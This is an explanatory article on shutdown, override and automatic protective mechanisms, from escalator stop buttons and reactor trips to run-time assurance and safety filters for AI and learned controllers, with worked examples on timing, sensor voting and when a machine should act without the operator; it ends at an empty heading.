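# Shutdown and override mechanisms for AI systems: when they should act without operator input

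## What counts as a shutdown, an override or an automatic intervention?

A shutdown mechanism takes a machine out of operation when carrying on would be dangerous. An override lets a person's command replace the machine's, or the reverse. Railways have had both since the nineteenth century, and aircraft and chemical plants have them too. Developers now fit versions of them to AI systems, including AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools, accounts or machines. In all these fields, designers have to decide whether the mechanism should wait for the operator, the person responsible for running or supervising the system while it works. An automatic intervention is an action the mechanism takes without an instruction from the operator at that moment. A protective layer is equipment or software that is separate from the normal controller and whose only task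 is to prevent harm.

### A stop that waited for a person

The red stop button on an escalator is one of the simplest shutdown mechanisms. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught his clothes, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Over the next 22 minutes, more than a dozen people walked past, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on reporting by NBC Boston and the Boston Globe. Two of them tried briefly to help, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. The inspector on duty, who was the closest the escalator had to an operator, was working through the checklist for opening the station. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died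 ten days later.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) uses the escalator as an easy case to compare with harder ones. Perez asks four questions about any stop: what can technically be halted, who may halt it, what evidence justifies halting it, and whose knowledge counts. None of these was an obstacle at Davis. The button works at once, anyone may press it, the danger was in plain view, and recognising it took no expertise. Somebody only had to think of the button and press it, but nobody did so for more than twenty minutes.

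One death is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and other evidence suggests that bystanders often do step in. Perez cites a study of surveillance footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. In June 2026 passers-by stopped another escalator that had caught a person's loose clothing, and the person was unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). After McCluskey's death, the Boston transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same Davis escalator caught a second rider in July, the person standing just ahead stopped it within about two minutes, and the rider had a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The campaign may have helped, but a single later case cannot establish that. Together, the cases show that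 the delay can vary widely when a stop depends on whoever is nearby.

Some escalators can also stop themselves. At Harvard Square in 2007, a woman had a seizure, fell and became caught in an escalator, which shut off automatically when it jammed, as Hill reported in the Harvard Crimson. She was still seriously injured. At Davis, staff examined the escalator afterwards, found no fault and put it back into service. Presumably nothing that morning reached a limit that would have stopped the steps, because an automatic stop covers only the dangers that someone decided to measure.

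### What sets off a stop

It helps to sort stops by their triggers, because each trigger fails in its own way.

An emergency stop is one that a person starts deliberately. It can fail because nobody presses the button, but people also press it without cause, and an escalator that halts abruptly can throw riders off their feet. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

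A dead-man's switch stops a machine when a person fails to do something. A train driver holds down a pedal or handle while driving, and if the driver lets go, the power cuts out and the brakes come on. Railways applied similar reasoning to signals. Crews clipped small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next train, and under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver who ran over one and then received no further signal had to treat the lack of a signal as a danger signal. A dead-man's switch can detect an absent or unconscious driver, but not one who makes a mistake while still holding the pedal down.

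A trip acts when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. Process plants rely heavily on trips. If pressure rises too far, for example, sensors, control logic and shutdown valves that are separate from the ordinary controls bring the plant to a defined condition. Trips are often designed so that a loss of power or signal has the same effect, which means a broken wire shuts the plant down instead of leaving it unprotected.

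The last trigger is an unanswered warning. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) gives the example of Auto-GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft. When the computer predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it sounds a "pull-up" warning. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing more, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the recovery. A dead-man's switch also depends on a missing human response, but it requires continuous proof that the driver is present, whereas Auto-GCAS looks for a response only after it has detected a specific danger.

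Automatic stops can also happen when they should not, for two different reasons. A nuisance activation happens when a protective layer works as designed in a situation that did not need it. For instance, a truck's brake assistant may brake hard because a car joining the motorway has moved in just ahead. A spurious trip comes from a fault in the protective layer. Perez describes an extreme example from 2017, when attackers planted malware in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Engineers can prevent more spurious trips by repairing the layer, but to reduce nuisance activations they usually have to change the limit or the sensing, with some risk of missing a real danger.

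### Emergency stop and protective stop

Machinery engineers distinguish deliberate stops from automatic ones. ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop, a deliberate stop that it defines as "initiated by a single human action". Once started, the emergency stop takes priority over everything else the machine is doing. Someone must then reset the device by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

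A safeguard starts a protective stop without a human decision, for example when a person breaks a light beam in front of a press or opens the gate to a robot's enclosure. Protective stops may happen many times in a shift, so designers often make them easy to recover from. In some installations, the machine can resume once the area is clear.

ISO 12100, the general standard on designing safe machinery, ranks safety measures. Designers should first remove the hazard, then guard against what is left, and use warnings and instructions for any remaining risk. In this scheme the emergency stop complements guarding, and ISO 13850 bars designers from using it as a substitute. Escalators have their own codes, but by this ranking the emergency stop that riders walked past at Davis was a backup, and none of the measures that should come before it had worked.

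Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people tend to avoid an emergency stop and let a doubtful process run, because stopping ends the whole process and restarting it may be slow and awkward. This is another reason to be wary of relying on emergency stops, though Herrmann argues from design and offers no measurements. The argument is plausible for a warehouse or a production line, where the person at the button knows what a restart involves. It explains much less about an escalator, where the passers-by had no production to protect.

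### Who overrides whom

"Override" can mean a human overriding a machine or a machine overriding a human. A person overrides a machine by pressing an emergency stop or disconnecting an autopilot. Auto-GCAS overrides the pilot, as does the envelope protection on some certified airliners, which can take control away from the crew to keep the aircraft within its flight limits. People who worry about "override" may mean either kind, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, a control that lets the pilot cancel any automatic action also lets a confused pilot cancel the right one.

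An operator and an automatic system can also give a machine opposing commands without either overriding the other. Inagaki describes the crash of an Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya in 1994. During the approach, the pilot unintentionally put the autopilot into go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilot still meant to land and pushed the nose down without following the procedure to cancel the mode. The autopilot corrected for this as for any disturbance, using the stabiliser to raise the nose, and the pilot pushed harder on the elevator. The aircraft eventually stalled and crashed. Both commands reached the control surfaces at once because the design had not settled which should replace the other. In *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, Harel would let the machine's command take priority only where immediate action is needed to avert an accident.

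How long an override lasts also matters. Herrmann notes that some truck drivers switch off the brake assistant near motorway entrances because of its unwanted braking, then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes an override that lets the driver suspend the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on and signals that it has done so.

### The AI and the layer around it

An AI usually does not need to take part in its own shutdown, though the phrase "shutting down the AI" can suggest that it must. The AI that steers a vehicle or carries out an office task is the normal controller. The protective layer is separate from it and may contain no AI. For example, a relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of what the software upstream is doing.

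Perez makes the equivalent point about AI agents. To send an email, a language model only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the account sends the message. That program is conventional software, so a person or another program can stop the activity by revoking a password or digital key, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever text the model produces next. Run-time assurance uses the same separation. A simple, verified monitor and backup controller take over from a complex controller near a safety limit.

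A protective layer can itself use AI, though. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it placed classifiers, which are models that sort requests by subject, in front of it. They diverted requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Each diversion is an automatic intervention but not a shutdown, because the user still gets an answer from the weaker model. Such a layer can also make kinds of mistakes that a pressure switch cannot, because it has to classify requests by subject.

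### How much the machine does unasked

Engineers often use Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale, published in 1992, to describe the division of work between person and machine. Inagaki and two colleagues added a level between 6 and 7 in 1997.

| Level | What the machine does | Acts without being told? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything | No |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | No |
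| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | No |
| 4 | Recommends one | No |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves | No |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Yes |
| 6.5 | Announces what it is about to do, then does it | Yes |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards | Yes |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person afterwards only if asked | Yes |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person afterwards | Yes |
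| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person | Yes |

The important boundary is between levels 5 and 6, where an operator's silence changes from refusal to consent. At level 6, the operator has a limited time to veto the action, called the veto window. Level 6.5 has no veto window. Inagaki added it specifically for emergencies that leave no time for a veto. An unannounced action can confuse the operator, who may then respond to the machine's behaviour instead of the danger, so the system gives a warning just before it acts, which is meant to prevent that surprise.

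Most cockpit warning systems leave the action to the pilot. The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) works out whether a pilot should climb or descend to miss another aircraft, and coordinates its advice with that aircraft if it also carries TCAS. The pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre, normally within five seconds. In July 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over southern Germany after one crew descended even though its system had advised it to climb. Auto-GCAS switches from warning to intervening during a single event. Inagaki places it at level 4 while it is only warning the pilot and at level 6 once the warning has gone unanswered, so no single level describes the system.

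The scale covers who decides and who finds out, but not whether the person can take back control afterwards or whether anyone can undo the action. Those questions matter for a stop, and two systems at level 7 may differ in both respects.

### A safe state is not always standstill

A stop should leave the system in what engineers call a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. For many machines that means standing still with the power off, but a passenger train between stations is an exception. Perez explains that on current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. If the train is between stations, it keeps running, and the driver chooses whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely.

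Stopping a system does not by itself make it safe. In July 2013, a crew parked a freight train loaded with crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, relying on both hand brakes and air brakes to hold it. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed, and no other locomotive was running to supply the air brakes. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

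Shutting a system down can also be dangerous. A chemical reactor may release its contents if someone just cuts the power, so its operators and automatic systems have to shut it down in a set order. IEC 60204-1, the electrical standard for machinery, distinguishes between removing power immediately and removing it after a controlled stop. The safe state is harder to specify for an AI agent. Halting the agent does not cancel the tasks it has already scheduled or the instructions it has already sent to other systems, so somebody has to find and cancel each of them before the activity stops.

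## How does a protective layer detect danger and act?

A protective layer measures some property of a system, predicts how that property will change and compares the prediction with a limit. Near the limit, it may warn the operator. If the danger persists, it acts. It then either hands control back or latches, holding the system in the safe state until somebody resets it. Many layers omit some of these steps. A pressure switch acts without predicting or warning, and a relief valve needs no electronics. Prediction lets a layer act earlier when a danger is developing fast and later when it is developing slowly, but it adds a calculation that can be wrong.

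### How long until the accident?

Harel illustrates the prediction with a system that normally runs between 10 and 40 °C and becomes dangerous at 80 °C. The temperature is 35 °C, and recent readings show it rising by 2 °C a minute. If the trend continues, the time to accident is:

(80 − 35) ÷ 2 = 22.5 minutes

Harel would warn the operator at 60 °C and let the automation take over at 70 °C. At this rate, the warning comes after 12.5 minutes and the takeover after 17.5 minutes. The operator has five minutes to respond to the warning, and the protective layer then has five minutes to stop the rise. Both periods are shorter if the temperature rises faster.

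| Rise per minute | Warning at 60 °C | Takeover at 70 °C | Danger at 80 °C | Time left after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 12.5 min | 17.5 min | 22.5 min | 5 min |
| 5 °C | 5 min | 7 min | 9 min | 2 min |
| 10 °C | 2.5 min | 3.5 min | 4.5 min | 1 min |

The intervention takes time too. Suppose the cooling water needs three minutes to halt the rise. At 2 °C per minute, a takeover at 70 °C halts the rise at 76 °C. At 5 °C per minute, the temperature passes 80 °C one minute before the cooling takes effect. A fixed temperature limit therefore suits only some rates of rise. The protective layer can instead start cooling when the predicted time to accident falls to three minutes plus a margin for error. Without the margin, cooling would start at 74 °C for the slower rise and 65 °C for the faster one.

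The trend is also uncertain. If each thermometer reading may be off by half a degree, two readings a minute apart can show a true rise of 2 °C as 1 to 3 °C, which puts the accident between 15 and 45 minutes away. Readings ten minutes apart narrow the range to about 21 to 24 minutes, but a ten-minute average is slow to show that the rise has sped up. The rise does speed up in a runaway chemical reaction, because the heat it produces accelerates the reaction. If the temperature starts rising at 2 °C a minute and that rate doubles every ten minutes, it reaches 80 °C after about 13.6 minutes, nine minutes sooner than the straight-line prediction.

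A cautious designer assumes that the accident will happen at the earliest plausible time. Harel applies the same rule to several sensors. If temperature and pressure imply different times to accident, the layer should use the shorter one. This protects against acting too late, but one sensor that wrongly implies too short a time is enough to cause a needless intervention.

A warning must leave enough time for both the person and the machine to respond. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) deals with test pilots who fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers only partly know, and who need an alert while they can still abort. The proposed monitor sets its alert threshold from simulated flights using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the size of past prediction errors to keep the error rate below a chosen level. This limit on the error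 rate holds only as far as real flights resemble the simulated ones.

### When it is already too late to stop

For a protective layer, a state is safe only if an intervention can still keep the system within its limits. A system can be within its limits now and still be certain to break them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer brake in time.

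For a braking car, the boundary is easy to calculate. If the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the highest safe speed in metres per second is the square root of 2 × 5 × the distance to the wall in metres. That is 20 metres per second (72 km/h) at 40 metres from the wall, and 10 metres per second at 10 metres. A layer that checked only the distance would act too late for a fast car or needlessly early for a slow one.

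Most machines have no such simple formula. Engineers can map the safe states in advance, which leaves little to compute during operation but becomes impractical for complicated systems. Alternatively, the layer can simulate its own rescue manoeuvre many times a second and act when the simulation shows that the manoeuvre will soon stop working. Hobbs and colleagues note that these simulations become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they run. The layer also has to repeat them fast enough to keep up with the machine.

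### A simple guard for a controller nobody can verify

Aviation authorities require that the most serious failures be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues put at about one per billion flight hours. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying, so testing alone cannot show that a controller meets the standard. For conventional software, engineers add evidence from design, review and analysis. Such evidence is much harder to produce for a learned controller, such as a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote.

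Run-time assurance avoids the problem by checking the controller's commands while it operates. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which engineers described under that name in 1998. Sha later summed up the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity", according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*. A Simplex system repeats a short cycle many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
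2. The monitor calculates the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state, a switch passes the command on.
4. If it could not, the switch sends the backup controller's command instead.

Suppose the system starts in a safe state, meaning one from which the backup works. Every command that passes the check leads to another safe state. If a command fails the check, the backup takes over from the current state, which is already safe. The system therefore stays safe after every cycle, whatever the complex controller proposes. The proof doesn't depend on how that controller chooses its commands, so it could be a neural network, a human pilot or a random number generator, and developers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

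The proof depends on the monitor, the switch, the backup and the model that predicts the next state. Engineers can verify these parts because they do less than the main controller. For example, a backup that brings a drone to a hover does not have to complete a delivery. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the backup does not need to be verified in advance if the system checks plans as it runs. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this works because the system can still follow the last plan that passed when the backup fails to find a new safe one. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

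ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns the idea into requirements for drones. ASTM is an international standards organisation. Its version has four parts around the complex function:

- An input manager checks incoming data. For instance, it rejects a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees.
- A safety monitor looks for misbehaviour.
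- One or more recovery functions provide safe commands.
- A switch ensures that exactly one source controls the aircraft at any time.

F3269 uses two limits, one inside the other. Crossing the inner limit starts a recovery, and crossing the outer one means the protective system has failed. The gap between them must leave enough time to detect the problem, choose and start a recovery function, switch to it, and complete the recovery. This is the time-to-accident sum again, with the duration of the intervention included.

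The standard also requires designers to identify where the protection applies. It applies only where at least one monitor can detect the misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can deal with it. A drone whose only recovery function is to land on the spot has no protection over a lake, however good its monitor is. Designers must either add a recovery function for such places or keep the drone away from them.

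Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the protective parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed for its task. The arrangement saves effort because these parts are simpler to check. NASA has tested it in flight on small drones. Ancel (2024) describes how the protective software ran independently of an unassured autopilot and could start a contingency manoeuvre itself or leave it to the pilot.

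A system with several limits may also have to choose between them. If a drone is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, climbing straight ahead would avoid the ground but take it further towards or past the airspace boundary. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that responds to the most critical danger first, even if that may mean crossing the boundary. An integrated design can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

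### The barrier condition

A Simplex switch can be abrupt, since the backup may brake as hard as it can even when a small correction would do. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It assigns the system a safety margin, h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter then accepts a command only if:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which the margin would change under that command. On the right, α is a function that equals zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin grows. The condition lets the margin shrink, but more slowly as less of it remains, and not at all when it is zero. When a command breaks the condition, the filter usually substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

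For a robot that can change its speed almost instantly, h could be its distance from a wall and α(h) half that distance per second. The robot may then approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is four metres away, and at up to half a metre per second when it is one metre away. If it obeys the rule, it slows down continuously and never reaches the wall.

The same rule fails for the car in the earlier example. At 40 metres it allows a speed of 20 metres per second, but the limit falls as the car gets closer, and staying within it would require braking at 10 metres per second squared, twice what the brakes can do. The designer has to define h differently, for example as the distance that would remain after a full stop. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a suitable safe region the key challenge of the method, because there must always be a command that the machine can carry out and that satisfies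 the condition.

Shielding applies a similar test to software that learns by trial and error. Before the software acts, a shield checks the chosen action against written safety rules and blocks any action that would break them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield worked without information about the learner's inner workings, but it needed an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations, so that it had something to check actions against. In most experiments, the shield also improved learning.

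*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes September 2024 tests of a barrier-based filter on a modified F-16 with a human pilot. The filter blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre and gives the backup more weight as the safety margin shrinks. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot pushed towards a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. The system completed all 14 test points over five flights.

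The flights showed small imperfections. The acceleration on the pilot exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft's response was more complex than the model assumed. Near the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as the balance shifted between pilot and backup. The engineers could have reduced this by taking more control from the pilot, but chose not to. The mathematical guarantee covers a simplified aircraft, a point mass flying without wind, so the flights are important evidence about the real one, but they included only 14 tests. Even if these were independent trials, 14 straight successes could not rule out a failure rate of nearly one in five at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

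Engineers disagree about whether barrier filters give smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering (rapid switching back and forth) with Simplex designs, and present barrier filters as a remedy that needs more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists both chattering and computing load as weaknesses of barrier filters, and presents Simplex as the better choice where computing power and time are short. Smoothness probably depends on the implementation, since a filter that is smooth in theory can jitter when a computer updates it in steps.

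Correcting a controller's commands may also be the wrong remedy when the problem is poor information. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways of protecting learned controllers that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. Both used the same worst-case estimate of the drones' positions. Using it to filter the controllers' commands brought no measurable improvement in safety, but feeding it into the controllers cut near midair collisions by 90 per cent. The controllers had learned to resolve conflicts over several steps, and the filter disrupted those manoeuvres because it looked only one step ahead. The comparison covers one task and one type of filter, but it gives designers a reason to check a controller's inputs before overriding its commands. Changing the inputs only helps if the controller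 has already learned to avoid collisions.

### How many sensors have to agree?

A faulty sensor can miss a real danger or cause a spurious trip. Designers therefore often fit several channels, each with its own sensor and wiring, and set how many must call for a trip before one happens. Suppose that each channel fails to respond to 1 per cent of real dangers and has a 2 per cent chance of a false signal in any year. If the channels fail independently, the results are:

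| Channels needed for a trip | Real dangers missed | Chance of a false trip per year |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1% | 2% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 4% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |

If either of two channels can stop the machine, the system misses a danger only when both fail, and the chance of that is 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent. But a false signal from either channel also stops the machine, which nearly doubles the false trips. Requiring both channels to agree makes false trips rarer but missed dangers more common. If two of three channels must agree, it takes two failures to miss a danger and two false signals to cause a needless stop. There are three possible pairs, so each chance is about three times that of a single pair. The 0.12 per cent figure for needless stops is calculated as if any two false signals in the same year coincided.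 If technicians repair faulty channels quickly, the true figure is lower.

The right design for a protective layer depends on the consequences of missing a danger and of raising a false alarm. Hobbs and colleagues compare a lift door with an aircraft that avoids collisions automatically. The door must almost never fail to detect a person in its way, but an occasional false alarm matters little because people can take the stairs. Unnecessary manoeuvres by the aircraft interrupt its mission and may lead pilots to switch the system off.

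The 1 per cent also depends on maintenance. A protective channel may sit idle for years, so a fault can go unnoticed until a test or a real danger reveals it. If a fault occurs on average once in 50 years and technicians test the channel every year, the fault lasts about six months before they find it, so the channel is out of action about 1 per cent of the time. Testing every two years would double that.

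All these figures hold only if the channels fail independently, and often they don't. Harel describes how maintenance staff in Lima left adhesive tape over the static ports of a Boeing 757 in October 1996. The instruments use air pressure from these openings to calculate altitude and airspeed. Both readings became unreliable, conflicting alarms sounded, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 70 people on board. Extra instruments connected to the same blocked ports would also have given wrong readings.

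Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They usually model it with a beta factor, the share of failures that disable all the channels together (Rahimi and Rausand, 2013, *Monitoring human and organizational factors influencing common-cause failures of safety-instrumented system*). With a beta factor of 5 per cent, one failure in 20 disables every channel. In the example, either-of-two then misses about 0.06 per cent of dangers instead of 0.01 per cent, and two-of-three misses about 0.08 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Adding identical sensors cannot bring either figure below 0.05 per cent.

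The trade website Instrumentation Tools reports that many plants assume a beta factor between 1 and 5 per cent when they follow good engineering practice, and warns that it can be much higher when they do not. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) derived beta factors from about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six petroleum facilities. Their values were higher than those in many data sources, so calculations based on the usual assumptions may overstate reliability. Designers can use different types of sensor, measure different quantities or have separate teams do the maintenance, but each of these steps removes only some of the shared causes of failure.

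### Process plants

A chemical plant's ordinary control system might control a reactor's temperature by adjusting a cooling valve. If the thermometer sticks at a normal reading, the control system will not respond to overheating, and neither will a trip that relies on the same thermometer. Trips therefore have their own equipment, called a safety instrumented system. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, requires the designer to keep this system separate enough from the ordinary controls that a fault in one does not disable the other.

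The standard grades each safety function by how often it may fail when needed. The limit is one time in 10 at safety integrity level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and one in 1,000 at level 3. These limits apply to the whole chain from sensor to valve. Three sensors with two-of-three voting may miss only 0.03 per cent of dangers, but if they act through a single valve that sticks 1 per cent of the time, the function still fails about 1 per cent of the time it is needed.

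Perez uses the process plant as the model of a sequenced shutdown. In a reactor whose contents generate heat, the safety system might first close the feed valves to stop more material from entering. The cooling water and the stirrer have to keep running because the material already in the vessel continues to react. If the pressure still rises, the system may open a vent to a containment tank or inject a chemical that stops the reaction. Designers often put position sensors on the valves so that the system can confirm each step before it begins the next.

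Once the temperature falls, the system needs a rule for when to return control. If it did so as soon as the temperature dropped below the limit, whatever caused the overheating might push it up again, and the plant could cycle between tripping and restarting. One remedy is to set a lower limit for release, for instance tripping at 70 °C and releasing at 60 °C. Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns control as soon as the limit is no longer crossed, and latched if it waits for a separate release condition. The release may be automatic, as in the ground-collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft, which returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

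IEC 61511 calls for a stricter form of latching, in which the process has to stay in the safe state after a trip until someone resets the system, unless the plant's safety specification allows otherwise. A reading can return to normal while the cause remains, so the reset gives staff a chance to find the cause before the process leaves the safe state. A plant can usually tolerate the delay, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and its pilot has to regain control within seconds.

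### Reactor trips

A nuclear reactor trip combines most of these methods. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, several channels measure each important quantity, such as the neutron level or the coolant pressure, and a common arrangement trips the reactor when two of four agree. The trip opens circuit breakers and cuts the current to the magnetic mechanisms that hold the control rods above the core. The rods fall into the core under gravity within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. The trip, like many others, also acts if the power fails.

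Immediately after the trip, radioactive decay still produces heat at about 6 per cent of the reactor's full power, and an hour later at more than 1 per cent. In a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, that is about 180 megawatts at first. Cooling therefore has to continue long after the control rods are in. At Fukushima in March 2011, the operating reactors tripped automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

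Operators can trip the reactor by hand, but they should not be able to interrupt a protective action by accident or because one reading has returned to normal. IEEE 603, an American standard for nuclear safety systems, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started. Operators must then act deliberately to return the safety systems to normal.

The protective system in a reactor or chemical plant usually counts a failed sensor as a vote to shut down, because an unnecessary shutdown is costly but normally safe. The fighter aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system instead disengages when a subsystem it relies on fails, because a sudden manoeuvre based on bad data could itself cause a crash.

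## When is it better not to wait for the operator?

The consequences of a needless intervention affect how a protective layer should respond to a failed sensor. They matter just as much when the sensors work and a hazard seems to be developing, because the designer has to choose between an immediate automatic intervention and leaving the response to the operator.

### Comparing the expected losses

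The choice depends on six quantities:

- p is the chance that the hazard is real, given the evidence so far.
- q is the chance that the operator deals with a real hazard in time.
- r is the chance that the machine deals with it in time.
- h is the chance that the operator intervenes needlessly when there is no hazard.
- L is the loss from an accident.
- C is the cost of an unneeded intervention, in the same units as L.

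Each choice has one expected loss if the hazard is real and another if it is not.

| | Hazard is real (chance p) | No hazard (chance 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine acts | (1 − r)L | C |
| Machine waits for the operator | (1 − q)L | hC |

Weighting each entry by its probability gives the expected loss of each choice:

Acting: p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)C

Waiting: p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)hC

Acting is better when its expected loss is smaller. Collecting the accident terms on one side and the intervention terms on the other gives:

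p(r − q)L > (1 − p)(1 − h)C

The left side is the loss from accidents that the machine would prevent but the operator would not. The right side is the loss from the machine's needless interventions, minus the loss from those the operator would have made anyway.

As an illustration, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the hazard is real. The operator handles 60 per cent of real hazards, and the machine handles 95 per cent. The operator intervenes needlessly 10 per cent of the time. An accident causes 1,000 units of harm.

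| Cost of an unneeded intervention (C) | Operator's success rate (q) | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 70 | 3.6 | Act |
| 100 | 0.6 | 70 | 72 | Wait, narrowly |
| Any | 0.97 | −4 | Zero or more | Wait |

When an intervention costs 5 units, the machine should act even though four out of five interventions will be needless. At 100 units, acting and waiting are almost equally good, and raising p from 0.20 to 0.21 would change which is better. Few designers know p that precisely, so they usually can't rely on the calculation to decide such a case. In the last row, the operator deals with the hazard better than the machine does, so the machine should wait even if intervening costs nothing.

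### What the comparison leaves out

The inequality's biggest omission is time. It compares acting now with leaving the problem to the operator permanently, but a protective layer can often wait a few seconds and still act. During those seconds the evidence improves, which may expose a false alarm, and the operator may solve the problem. Waiting does little harm as long as the machine's own chance of success stays high. Harel's rule therefore ties the takeover to the predicted time to accident.

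If there is time, the operator can try first and the machine can respond to any hazard the operator misses. In the example, the operator misses 40 per cent of real hazards and the machine would miss 5 per cent of those, so together they would miss 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the machine alone. This improvement depends on the two failing independently and on the operator's attempt not making the machine's task harder.

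*Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (Atkins, 2009) proposes a policy in which the human keeps ultimate authority until the risk becomes grave. The automation warns the operator if there is time, then overrides just in time and only enough to restore a safe state. The difficulty is in defining "grave", because if the threshold is set too late, the automation's manoeuvre will no longer work.

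A veto window is another intermediate choice. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a computer simulation of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. It compared automation that needs the operator's approval, automation that acts unless the operator vetoes it, and automation that acts and then informs the operator. The veto design gave the shortest expected completion time, but acting and then informing put the least mental load on the operator, so a designer has to trade speed against workload.

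The inequality also holds its inputs fixed, although the design can change them. Operators who know that a machine will step in may watch less closely, which lowers q. If it often intervenes needlessly, they may switch it off, which reduces r to zero. C may also be far larger than an inconvenience, because some needless interventions cause accidents.

### How often the alarm is right

Designers can easily overestimate p. Even if a sensor detects almost every hazard, most of its alarms may be false because real hazards are rare. In a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1998), Parasuraman and Hancock work through the arithmetic for an example car collision warning system that detects 99.23 per cent of impending collisions and gives a false alarm in only 0.5 per cent of safe situations.

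If 1,000 out of a million driving situations would lead to a collision unless the driver acted, the system would detect about 992 of them. It would also sound a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of the 999,000 safe situations, or 4,995 times, so only about one alarm in six would be real. If only 100 of the million situations were dangerous, about one alarm in 50 would be real.

Parasuraman and Hancock also used traffic measurements from a motorway in Albuquerque. A simulation based on them gave 173 crashes for every million times the vehicle in front stopped. At that rate, even if a system caught 99.99 per cent of dangers and gave false alarms in only 0.01 per cent of safe situations, only about two in three of its alarms would be right.

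Parasuraman and Hancock want the chance that a warning is true to be above one half, because people tend to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. An automatic intervention has a different threshold. With the illustrative numbers above, acting is worthwhile when p exceeds about 1.3 per cent if the cost is 5 units, or about 20 per cent if the cost is 100 units. An alarm that is right one time in 50 would therefore be nearly useless as a warning, but it could justify an automatic action with a low enough cost.

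However, a machine that acts on a one-in-50 chance of a hazard will intervene needlessly an average of 49 times for every real hazard. An action that causes almost no trouble once may become intolerable at that frequency, so the designer has to include the operator's growing irritation in C.

### The takeoff decision

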